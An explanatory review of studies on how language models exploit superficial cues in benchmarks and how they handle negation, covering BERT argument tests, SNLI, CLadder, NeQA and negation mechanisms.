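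*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) uses an artificial arithmetic task in which a shortcut is easy to tell apart from a calculation. The model must calculate (a − b) × c, writing the result of the subtraction before the product. Numbers wrap around at 38, so 38 counts as 0. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are, so skipping the subtraction is harmless. If c is 19, the answer can only be 0 or 19, but which one depends on whether a − b is odd or even. Throughout training, the model relied on skipping the subtraction more when c was 0, 2 or 19 than it did on problems in general.

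A test set from the same source as the training data contains the same superficial correlations. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, on SNLI, and it labelled 89.4% of the validation pairs correctly. A second copy, trained and tested on only the hypotheses, scored 61.6%. Guessing would score about 33%, and nobody can tell from a hypothesis alone whether an unseen caption supports it. The 61.6% is therefore a better baseline, as Román Jaimes suggests. But it measures how much a model could gain from cues in the hypothesis. A model that sees both sentences may get many of the same answers by comparing them.

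### Judging an argument without reading it

Tests that remove part of the input became well known through a case where superficial cues seemed to explain all of a model's success. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. After fine-tuning on only 1,210 examples, BERT scored 77.0% on a test of argument comprehension in the best of 20 training runs, while people without training for the task averaged 79.8%.

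Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to choose the warrant, the unstated assumption that connects them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim. Answering takes some knowledge of search engines and monopolies, which Niven and Kao doubted BERT had.

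In this example, the right warrant contains "not" and the wrong one doesn't. Niven and Kao defined three quantities to measure how useful such a cue is:

applicability = number of questions in which the cue appears in exactly one of the two warrants

productivity = share of those questions in which the warrant with the cue is the right one

coverage = applicability ÷ number of all questions

With two possible answers, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 50%. Suppose a model picks the warrant containing "not" when only one of the two warrants contains it, and guesses otherwise. Its expected accuracy is then coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × 50%. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

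| Part of the dataset | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 59.9% |
| Validation | 62% | 44% | 55.3% |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 51.5% |
| All | 61% | 64% | 57.0% |

"Not" is the strongest single-word cue in the dataset, but relying on it beats guessing by only about 1.5 points on the test set, so BERT's score can't come from that word alone. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are", and predictive word pairs such as "will not". BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler models did. They concluded that it had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues, so a more capable learner may use cues that are harder to find.

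To see how far cues of all kinds could take BERT, Niven and Kao trained it with parts of the question missing:

| What BERT saw | Median accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

Without the claim and the reason, there is no argument to complete, yet BERT still reached 71%. Niven and Kao noted that adding the reasons gained about four points and adding the claims about two, which together account for the six-point gap to BERT's best score with the full question. This sum is less convincing than the 71% itself because it compares the best runs. In the median run, adding either part made the result worse. BERT also sometimes fails to train on small datasets, as it did in five of the 20 runs with the full question, so both the best and median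 scores are noisy.

Their second experiment is stronger. They copied every question, negated the claim and swapped the right and wrong warrants. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to it. Every word in the warrants now appears equally often in right and wrong answers. A model that looks only at the warrants will choose the same one for both versions of a question and get one of the two right, so its accuracy will be 50% and its consistency 0%. BERT, trained on the original questions, averaged 50.4% on this mirrored test and reached 53.3% in its best run.

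This shows that BERT's 77% accuracy was not evidence that it understood the arguments. If it had chosen warrants because they fitted the claim, it should have changed its choice when the claim changed and kept at least some of its advantage over guessing.

This result does not show that BERT was unable to learn the task. BERT could do well in training using the warrants alone, so training did little to make it use the claim, and 1,210 examples are few. Niven and Kao mention in a footnote that BERT scored above chance after training on mirrored questions. They attribute this to further cues in combinations of claims and warrants, but left the details to another paper. Their experiments support the conclusion that BERT learned "nothing about argument comprehension" well for the model trained on the original questions, but provide little evidence about later models or better training data.

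### The same hypothesis with two premises

Román Jaimes built a similar test for SNLI, in which each hypothesis appears with two premises that require different labels. In one premise, two boys jump on a trampoline, and the hypothesis is that the boys are outside. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote the premise so that they jump inside, which changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Two language models checked each new pair, and Román Jaimes inspected the set by hand. The set has 468 families of two examples, chosen because their hypotheses contain the strongest cues.

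| Model | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on the new set | Consistency on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees premise and hypothesis | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Sees hypothesis only | 61.6% | 49.3% | 0% |

As with the mirrored warrants, a model that sees only the unchanged part can get at most one answer right in each family. The second model's consistency is therefore 0% by design, and its accuracy of 49.3% is just under the maximum of 50%. These percentages fit a model that got one answer right in 461 of the 468 families. The cues still led to a right answer in nearly every family, but each family now also had a question on which they gave the wrong answer. Román Jaimes instead describes the result as a collapse towards the 41.7% that a model would get by always giving the most common label.

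The model that saw both sentences did much better, getting both answers right in 297 families. For the remaining families, the published percentages fit 170 with one right answer and only one with none. If the model's right answers had been scattered at random, about 16 families would have had none. The model was almost as inconsistent as its accuracy allowed, since the lowest possible consistency at 81.6% accuracy is 63.2%.

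Román Jaimes's result is what one would expect if the model kept its answer when the caption changed, or if it got almost every original right and many of the rewritten pairs wrong. Both patterns are consistent with reliance on cues, but harder or wrongly labelled rewrites could also have contributed, and Román Jaimes doesn't report accuracy separately for originals and rewrites.

Further training on pairs built the same way raised accuracy on the new set to about 90% and consistency to 81.0%. When Román Jaimes used only such pairs, accuracy on ordinary SNLI questions fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When a fresh sample of the original data was mixed in at each pass, accuracy fell only to 88.4%, and consistency rose by the same amount as before. The model learned to pay more attention to the premise. But the new training pairs came from the same procedure as the test and targeted much the same phrases,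 so the gain may be smaller on other cues.

### Cues in the logic itself

More careful annotators could have avoided the cue "nobody is". In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that other cues are unavoidable because they follow from the rules of logic. They created simple puzzles about a person called Alice. Each puzzle lists facts ("Alice is smart") and rules ("If smart, evil"), and the task is to decide whether a further statement about Alice can be proved from them. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't matter. A puzzle uses between 5 and 30 of them, has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and takes at most six steps of reasoning.

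Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT could solve these puzzles. BERT processes text in successive layers, and they set the weights by hand so that each layer after the first applies every rule whose conditions are already proved and adds the conclusions to the known facts. A version with n layers can solve any puzzle that takes up to n − 2 steps. The hand-built model got every puzzle right, so a lack of capacity would not explain any failures by a trained model.

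They then trained ordinary copies of BERT on puzzles from two generators. The first picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements are provable. The second decides at random which statements should be provable and then picks facts and rules to match. Either can produce any puzzle in the set, though with different probabilities. Each dataset had 560,000 puzzles, spread evenly over zero to six steps. The table shows accuracy by number of steps.

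| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered answers first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

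The logic is the same in every row, so a model that had learned it would do equally well on both kinds of puzzle. But accuracy on the hardest puzzles dropped from 95.5% to 57.3% when the generator changed. Training on both kinds helped only until a small change to the second generator, which gave statements more alternative proofs, brought six-step accuracy down to 55.2%.

One superficial correlation is between the number of rules in a puzzle and its answer. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so puzzles with more rules tend to have more provable statements. In the rules-first data, the right answer was "True" for more than half of the puzzles with over 40 rules, and for 92.7% of those with 80. The number of rules is therefore good evidence about the answer, though it doesn't prove it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the puzzles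 are generated.

To test whether BERT was using the count, Zhang and colleagues made a version of the rules-first data in which "True" and "False" were equally common at every count up to 80. The model trained on the original data scored 88.3% on six-step puzzles from this balanced set, down from 95.5%. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on puzzles from the other generator, compared with 57.3% for the original model, so removing one cue helped but left the model far from solving the puzzles.

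Removing several cues at once is expensive. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "True", balancing them means discarding most of those puzzles and keeping only as many as there are with the answer "False". That leaves a share 2(1 − p) of the original number. To end up with as many as before, one has to start with this many times the data:

k = 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − p))

Among the puzzles with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "True", so k is about 5.5. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule lengths raises the share to 97.5% and k to 20. Also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises them to 99.1% and 55.6. These values of k are minimums, because other combinations may be more lopsided. Balancing only the number of rules, and only up to 80 rules, required generating 5.6 million puzzles.

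Zhang and colleagues conclude that such features are countless and that removing them all is infeasible. Their figures make this plausible for randomly generated data, though they measured how hard removal is for only three features. Even if the features remain in the data, a model need not use them. The hand-built BERT ignores them all, and because they almost never determine the answer with certainty, a model cannot reach 100% accuracy by following them alone. In the experiments, ordinary training on right answers did not lead BERT to the hand-built solution. Zhang and colleagues expect the same of other neural models, but they tested only BERT, which gives its answer without writing any steps.

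### Cues in larger models

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether much larger models still relied on such cues by adding irrelevant remarks, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses of inference questions. The remark is always true, so the right label stays the same. Adding such remarks reduced the accuracy of GPT-4, then a leading model, from 85.6% to 54.3% when its prompt contained no solved examples.

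Not all of that drop comes from the negation. In another version of the test, Yuan and colleagues repeated a remark without a negation, such as "and red is red", five times, and GPT-4 scored 67.4%. The two versions differ in more than the word "not", so the comparison is rough, but strange additions of any kind seem to have lowered the model's score. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

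A subtler cue is the grammatical pattern of a sentence. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 factual statements in which each type of fact had its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries always used one sequence, for example, and facts about genres another. The largest model completed 94% of the statements correctly with the usual pattern, but only 40% with a pattern from a different type of fact. Replacing words with their antonyms while keeping the pattern barely changed its accuracy (93%). The model had learned to rely partly on the pattern. The pattern alone was not enough, since putting random words in it lowered accuracy to 13%.

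Shaib and colleagues made the link between pattern and subject perfect on purpose, so their result shows that models can learn such a cue but not how often they do. They found a similar drop in GPT-4o on a sentiment test, from 69% to 36%, but call this result speculative because they don't know whether the model had trained on that data. Some of the drop also comes from their method, which counts a pattern as familiar if the model answers correctly with it and unfamiliar if the model answers incorrectly, so the model is bound to do better on the familiar ones. They did not test reasoning models.

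The latest evidence concerns CLadder, a program that has generated yes/no questions about cause and effect since 2023. Fresh questions protect a benchmark against memorised answers, such as those to well-known logic puzzles, but not against cues in the templates, which stay the same. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) identifies several such cues. In one type of question, two things have a common effect but no influence on each other. The right answer is always "No" if the question asks whether one affects the other and always "Yes" if it asks whether one does *not*, so a model can answer every question of this type correctly by checking for the word "not".

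To test how well such cues predict the right answer, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, using only surface features such as question length, the first few probabilities and the presence of certain words. It scored 86.8% on 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.5% with it. Four open models initially scored between 52% and 64%, and all scored above 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples.

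When Clarke and colleagues then removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Even without the probabilities needed to calculate an answer, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 had always answered one question correctly, but it was wrong almost every time after they deleted "hard" from "hard-working". They conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data on the internet.

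The deletions show that answers on the benchmark can be marked correct without using all the necessary information. They are weaker evidence that the models learned CLadder's own cues. Many questions give the chance of an outcome with and without some action, and ask whether the action makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers is the right method if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. A model that assumes there is no such influence when the question doesn't say otherwise will still get most answers right.

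The results for each question type also suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol and the random forest work differently. "Common effect" questions are the ones described above, and "changed past" questions are about what would have happened if one cause had been different.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 100.0% | 69.7% |
| Effect of an action | 96.8% | 99.1% |
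| Changed past | 48.6% | 93.4% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned that "not" indicates a "Yes" answer in the first type, it would have answered all of those questions correctly. In the third type, the surface features didn't help the random forest, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.4% right. It may have used cues that the forest didn't have, or it may have worked out the answers.

On CounterBench, an independent set of questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, all the commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. The random forest, trained only on CLadder's surface features, scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take the commercial models' failure as a sign that their CLadder scores don't reflect general causal reasoning. But the forest's success means that some of CLadder's cues also work on CounterBench, and Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the large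 models don't seem to use those cues.

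## Why models fail on negated questions

A model can answer a question correctly and still get the negated version wrong, because the negated version takes an extra step. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) splits the task into two steps, finding the answer to the plain question and then switching to a different answer. A model that improves only at the first step can get worse at negated questions.

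### Answering, then flipping

Zhang and colleagues built NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions with two options each. One question is what pushing on a pedal *isn't* an example of, with the options "speed" and "force". Pushing on a pedal is an example of force, so the right answer is "speed". The negations include verbs ("doesn't cause", "can't"), conjunctions ("not because"), prefixes ("unable") and instructions to choose the wrong answer.

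Let a be a model's accuracy on the plain questions, and m the chance that it flips to the other option when the question is negated. The model can be right in two ways. It can know the plain answer and flip, with probability a × m, or it can have the plain answer wrong and fail to flip, with probability (1 − a) × (1 − m). If flipping doesn't depend on whether the plain answer was right, then:

accuracy on negated questions = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

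| Accuracy on plain questions | Flips 10% of the time | Flips 50% of the time | Flips 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 82% |

The formula also equals ½ + 2(a − ½)(m − ½), so more knowledge lowers the score whenever the model flips its answer less than half the time.

Consistency barely rises when a model improves on plain questions but still rarely flips its answer for the negated versions. The model gets both a plain question and its negation right only if it knows the answer and flips it, which happens with probability a × m, where a is its accuracy on plain questions and m is how often it flips. For a model that flips 10% of the time, raising plain accuracy from 60% to 90% raises consistency only from 6% to 9%, while a benchmark without negated questions would show a gain of 30 points.

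Zhang and colleagues use the same formula in a simulation. They estimate m from a separate test, in which the model labels pairs of sentences, such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love", as the same or different. If t is the accuracy on that test, then m = (t − 50%) ÷ 50%. Under the formula, higher accuracy on plain questions therefore raises accuracy on negated ones only if t is above 75%. The estimate is rough, since a model may label two sentences as different and still not change its answer. Zhang and colleagues offer the formula to explain the general trend, not to predict scores.

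Larger models usually do better, so it was puzzling that they did worse on the negated questions in NeQA. In 2022, NeQA was one of four tasks selected in the first round of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Later that year, Wei and colleagues found that performance on some of these tasks recovered in still larger models, giving a U-shaped curve. Both patterns can result from the two steps of answering the plain question and flipping the answer when the question is negated. In GPT-3 and a further-trained series based on it, accuracy on plain questions rose steadily with size, while the ability to tell negated sentences from plain ones stayed low and then rose steeply. Suppose that three sizes of a model answer 60%, 75% and 95% of plain questions correctly, and flip their answers for negated questions 10%, 10% and 90% of the time. Their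 accuracy on negated questions is then 42%, 30% and 86%.

Zhang and colleagues tested four model families that are now old. When the prompt contained no solved examples, larger models were less accurate in three of the four. When it contained solved examples that answered the plain question first and then chose the other option, accuracy rose with size in all four. This shows that the models could follow the two steps when the prompt spelled them out, but it doesn't show that they had found the method themselves. The test used only 100 questions, chosen because larger models did clearly better on the plain versions. That choice makes the reversal easier to see, but the trend may be weaker on negated questions in general.

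A small training experiment suggests one reason why models are late to flip their answers when a question is negated. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences followed by a verdict, such as "This does suggest it is good", and varied the share of verdicts that contained "not". When the share was 0.01%, larger models were worse at completing negated verdicts. At 0.1%, performance first fell and then rose with size, and at 1%, larger models were better. Larger models were better at completing verdicts without "not" at all three shares. A model may therefore flip its answers too rarely because negation was rare in its training text.

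### The same answer with and without "not"

Flipping the answer is enough only when there are two options. An open question such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" requires the model to reject "Madrid" and give a different answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* on 105,048 pairs of plain and negated questions. They took the plain questions from six benchmarks on facts, logical puzzles and images, and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means".

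They then took the questions that a model had answered correctly in the plain version and counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version. If the answer changed, they also checked whether the new one was of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals.

| Model | Accuracy on plain questions | Same answer when negated | New answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
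| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |

The figures are averages over the six benchmarks, except those for Llama and OLMo, which cover only the four benchmarks without images. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the problem isn't confined to old or small models.

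The six open models were more likely to repeat their plain answer on the negated question when they had been more confident in it, as measured by the probability they gave to its words. The strength of this tendency varied between models. It conflicts with the simple two-step formula, which assumes that a model is equally likely to flip its answer regardless of what it knows. If models flip least on the facts they are most confident about, their accuracy on negated questions will be lower than their average flip rate suggests.

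Models also gave the same replacement answer to many negated questions of the same kind. If a model usually answers "What is not the capital of …?" with "Paris", it is right for Spain and wrong for France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues could compare, models changed their answers less often when the usual replacement was also the answer to the question without the negation.

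### Whether the questions are fair

Models may fail on negated questions because they treat the "not" as a mistake. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, since thousands of places would be correct answers, so a helpful reader might assume the "not" was a slip and answer "Madrid". The link with confidence also fits this explanation, because the more obvious the answer to the plain question is, the more the "not" looks like a mistake. Separate rates for "by no means" would help settle the matter, since people are unlikely to type that phrase by accident, but the published rates combine all four phrases.

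Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check each question for grammar, ambiguity and scope, and dropped 17% of them. But they instructed the model not to reject a question for being unusual or for having many right answers, so the screening didn't address this objection. They also didn't measure how people answer such questions. Without that comparison, a repetition rate of 40% or 50% doesn't directly show that a model failed to understand negation.

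The scoring seems reliable for repeated answers. GPT-5.6 Luna also did this scoring, although it was one of the models under test, and its decisions on repetition matched the majority of three human annotators in 98% of sampled cases. However, a changed answer can still be wrong. For example, when asked what the occupation of someone with two occupations is *not*, a model might switch from naming one to naming the other.

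Yoon and colleagues also don't say whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could write out any reasoning before answering. A model that writes "The capital is Madrid, so I need another city" has carried out the two steps in its text. The rates for these two models may therefore describe only answers given without written reasoning.

### How a model replaces an answer

The more distinctive part of the study examines what happens inside the open models when they handle negation correctly. In each layer, attention heads pass information from earlier words to later ones, and neurons then transform it at each position. The information needed to begin the answer must reach the last position of the prompt.

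Yoon and colleagues ran a model on the plain and negated versions of a question and copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other. They measured how far each change moved the model's preference from its answer to the negated question back towards its answer to the plain one, where 0% means no movement and 100% means a full return to its preference on the plain question.

In Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, "not" affects the last position mainly through other words. In early layers, its effect reaches the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", and in middle layers it passes from these and other words to the last position. Undoing the effect along either part of this route moved the model's preference by 15% to 22%, compared with 1.3% for the direct path from "not" to the last position.

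At the last position, negation changes the internal state in much the same direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without subtraction. It raised the rate from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B. It made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B at the layer compared here, although subtracting at earlier layers had some effect. The evidence for a single negation signal is therefore much stronger for Gemma than for the other models.

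According to Yoon and colleagues, the signal leads to three changes. Heads that normally retrieve the answer from a word like "Spain" attend less to that word. One such head gave these words 36.3% of its attention in plain questions and 8.6% in successfully negated ones. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons also make particular cities more likely answers, and they tend to promote the same ones whichever capital the question is about.

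To check that these parts matter, Yoon and colleagues put them back into the state they had on the plain question:

| Parts restored | Shift towards the original answer | Shift with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Five attention heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% |

The selected parts clearly contribute, but most of the effect of negation remains when all of them are restored. Their roles are also less distinct than the description suggests. Restoring only what the head in the example retrieves from the answer words shifted the preference by 0.8%. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change in the neurons that supposedly promote a replacement, the probability of the original answer fell sharply, and that of the replacement also fell slightly.

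When the model repeats its answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. When the model succeeds, the head's attention to the answer words drops by about three quarters, to 8.6%. When it fails, that attention starts at 38.1% and drops by only a little over half, to 17.2%. The model succeeded on some questions with one negating phrase and failed with another, and the head's attention to the answer words was also higher in those failures, so the difficulty of the facts doesn't fully explain the difference. Yoon and colleagues took 606 failures and strengthened the changes. The model still gave the original answer in 57.6% of them, compared with about 98% when they altered random parts instead. The other three models gave similar results.

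This is good evidence that the correction is often too weak, but it is less clear why it should be weakest for confident answers. Yoon and colleagues suspected that strongly supported answers are harder to overturn, so they tested whether the retrieving heads gave the original answer more support in failures than in successes. They found no sign of this in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was lower in failures.

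They contrast this with people, who in classic psychological accounts first understand the statement without the negation, then use it to work out what the negation excludes. The models instead seem to make the original answer less likely and a favourite answer more likely, without using one to choose the other. That would explain why they go wrong when the favourite is the answer they should avoid. The study did not test people, so the contrast relies on earlier research, some of which disputes that people work in separate steps.

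*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also finds that models have a working mechanism for negation, which builds up the negated concept and suppresses the original one, but it blames failures on shortcuts in later layers that override this mechanism. It reduces these with an intervention called Attention Sinking. Yoon and colleagues reply that the mechanism is too weak or biased, and note that the other study used a narrow set of templated prompts. Both explanations could be right, because whether the mechanism is overridden can depend on its own strength and on the strength of the shortcuts. The two explanations suggest different remedies, but Yoon and colleagues didn't compare theirs with Attention Sinking.

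### Training a stronger correction

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose is Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. A logit is the score that a model gives to each possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change that negation already makes to these scores and exaggerates it:

target score = plain score + β × (negated score − plain score)

With β = 1, the target is what the model already does. ALiT raises β, up to a limit of 20, until another word leads the original answer by as much as the original answer led the next-best word on the plain question.

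Suppose a model scores "Madrid" 10 and "Paris" 6 on the plain question, and negation changes these scores to 8 and 7. The model still answers "Madrid". The training target multiplies these changes by a factor β, chosen so that "Paris" wins by 4, the same margin by which "Madrid" led on the plain question. This requires a β of about 2.7 and gives target scores of about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started at 13 and negation had changed the scores by the same amounts, β would have to be about 4.7. The correction is therefore stronger for answers the model is surer of, and nobody has to specify which city it should name instead. A second part of the objective penalises changes to the model's answers on plain questions.

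Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, one of the six benchmarks, and compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give another answer of the same kind. Unlikelihood training only lowers the probability of the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer an alternative over the original. In the table, diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer among answers of the same kind.

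| Training | Changed answers, PopQA | Changed answers, other five | Right kind, other five | Diversity, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| ALiT | 97% | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Unlikelihood | 100% | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| DPO | 100% | 99% | 53% | 84% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO taught the model to avoid the original answer, but nearly half of its new answers on the other benchmarks were of the wrong kind. Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity to 8% on PopQA itself, although it otherwise looks slightly better than ALiT. The model had largely learned to give one stock answer per kind of question. This shortcut fails when the plain answer is also the model's most common replacement. In those cases, supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

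ALiT raised that share to 40.2%, and to 67.1% when the two answers differed. Both figures are well below its overall rates of 97% and 85%. That couldn't happen if all four figures averaged the same answers in the same way, and Yoon and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Taken at face value, the 40.2% figure means the model still repeated itself in most of the hardest cases. Accuracy on plain questions held steady under ALiT, and the average over four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

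The gains on the five other benchmarks show that what the model learned isn't specific to PopQA's questions. But all six benchmarks use the same four negating phrases and ask for an answer other than the usual one. A model could learn to avoid the usual answer whenever one of these phrases appears, and still be no better at inferences that depend on negation.

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The form of a negation can affect a model's accuracy as much as its presence. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences with words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir is probably going to a party, then he might be there. They asked about each conclusion in several ways, including "Is it *incorrect* that …?" and "Is it *not correct* that …?", two questions that should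 have the same answer. Accuracy averaged 52.3% when the negation was a prefix and 33.6% when it was the word "not".

Some of the strongest models had the largest gaps. The last column shows what they would have scored on the "not" questions if the answer key were reversed.

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" | "Not" questions, key reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
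| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |

A model that was confused by "not" would score about 50%. Three of these models score far below that, so they give the opposite of the expected answer quite reliably. English speakers often do the same, because they tend to hear "Is it not correct …?", like "Is the ground not wet?", as a request for agreement. Under that reading, the three models did slightly better with "not" than with a prefix. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and use the prefix questions as a control for it. The gap is therefore better evidence of how these models interpret a common English phrase than of an inability to handle negation.

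"Does it not follow that …?" has the same double meaning and had the lowest score of the negated forms in the main comparison, at 29.2%, while the others scored between 48.8% and 58.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B each scored 50% or 51% on "Does it follow …?" and "Does it not follow …?" combined, about what a model would score by giving the same answer to both.

A different problem affects the questions about invalid inferences. If Savir *might* be at the party, nothing follows about whether it is probable. Yet the correct answers in the answer key are "No" to "Is it true that it is probable?" and "Yes" to "Is it false that it is probable?". A careful reader could say "No" to both, because the premise settles neither. Asking whether it is *valid* or *invalid* to conclude that Savir will probably be there avoids this problem. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on that pair of questions,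 and between 85% and 88% on the forms about the conclusion itself.

Many weaker models had the simpler fault of favouring "Yes" or "No" regardless of the question. Qwen3 0.6B answered "Yes" nearly every time and still had 54.8% accuracy. To expose this bias, Hasan and colleagues computed accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "Yes" and those whose right answer is "No", and took the lower figure, which they call the competence floor. Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. Leaving out negated questions raised that number only to ten, so negation was not the main cause. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting wherever a model allowed it, so these results too describe immediate answers.

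Other negating words can change more of a question's meaning than they should. "What is *never* the capital of India?" adds a claim about all times to a question about the present. Of the questions Yoon and colleagues rejected for this reason during screening, 84% used "never". Their human annotators were unanimous about scope on only 71% of the "never" questions they checked. When people disagree about what a negated question means, a model's answer is weak evidence of how well it handles negation.

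### When "not" has several correct readings

Even a perfectly clear "not" can leave the right answer open. Suppose that a rota says "Ann is on duty if Bob is not on duty" and "Bob is on duty if Ann is not on duty". Is Ann on duty? Two arrangements satisfy the rules, one with Ann on duty and one with Bob. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, studied four established ways to interpret "not" in such rules, all taken from logic programming:

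| Reading | What it asks | Is Ann on duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Is it true in at least one consistent arrangement? | Yes |
| Skeptical | Is it true in every consistent arrangement? | No |
| Well-founded | Do the rules settle it without circularity? | Undefined |
| Negation as failure | Does the attempt to prove it succeed or fail? | The search never ends |

Bao and colleagues point out that the right reading of a negation depends on the field. The presumption of innocence resembles negation as failure, because a court treats a person as not guilty unless someone proves guilt. A benchmark that doesn't specify which reading it uses may mark a legitimate answer wrong.

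To tell whether models misunderstood the rules or chose a different reading of them, they generated 120 sets of rules, used solver programs to compute the answer under each reading, and told the models which reading to apply. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect under the other readings but got 81% right under the well-founded reading, where it tended to answer "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three older open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

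When the prompt didn't name a reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with each other on all 120 questions. They gave a definite answer only if at least one consistent arrangement existed and all such arrangements led to the same answer. Otherwise, they answered that it couldn't be determined. This policy is sensible but matches none of the four readings, so a benchmark built on any one of them would have marked some of their answers wrong.

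Long chains of nested negations were not the main difficulty. In a separate test of the three open models, accuracy did not decline steadily as the chain grew from zero to eight negations. For two of them, accuracy depended on whether the readings disagreed. Llama 3 8B scored 78% on rules for which every reading gives the same answer and between 30% and 51% on the rest. When Bao and colleagues put the same rules in a different order, the three open models changed their answer in 54% to 67% of cases, compared with 0% and 1% for the two best models.

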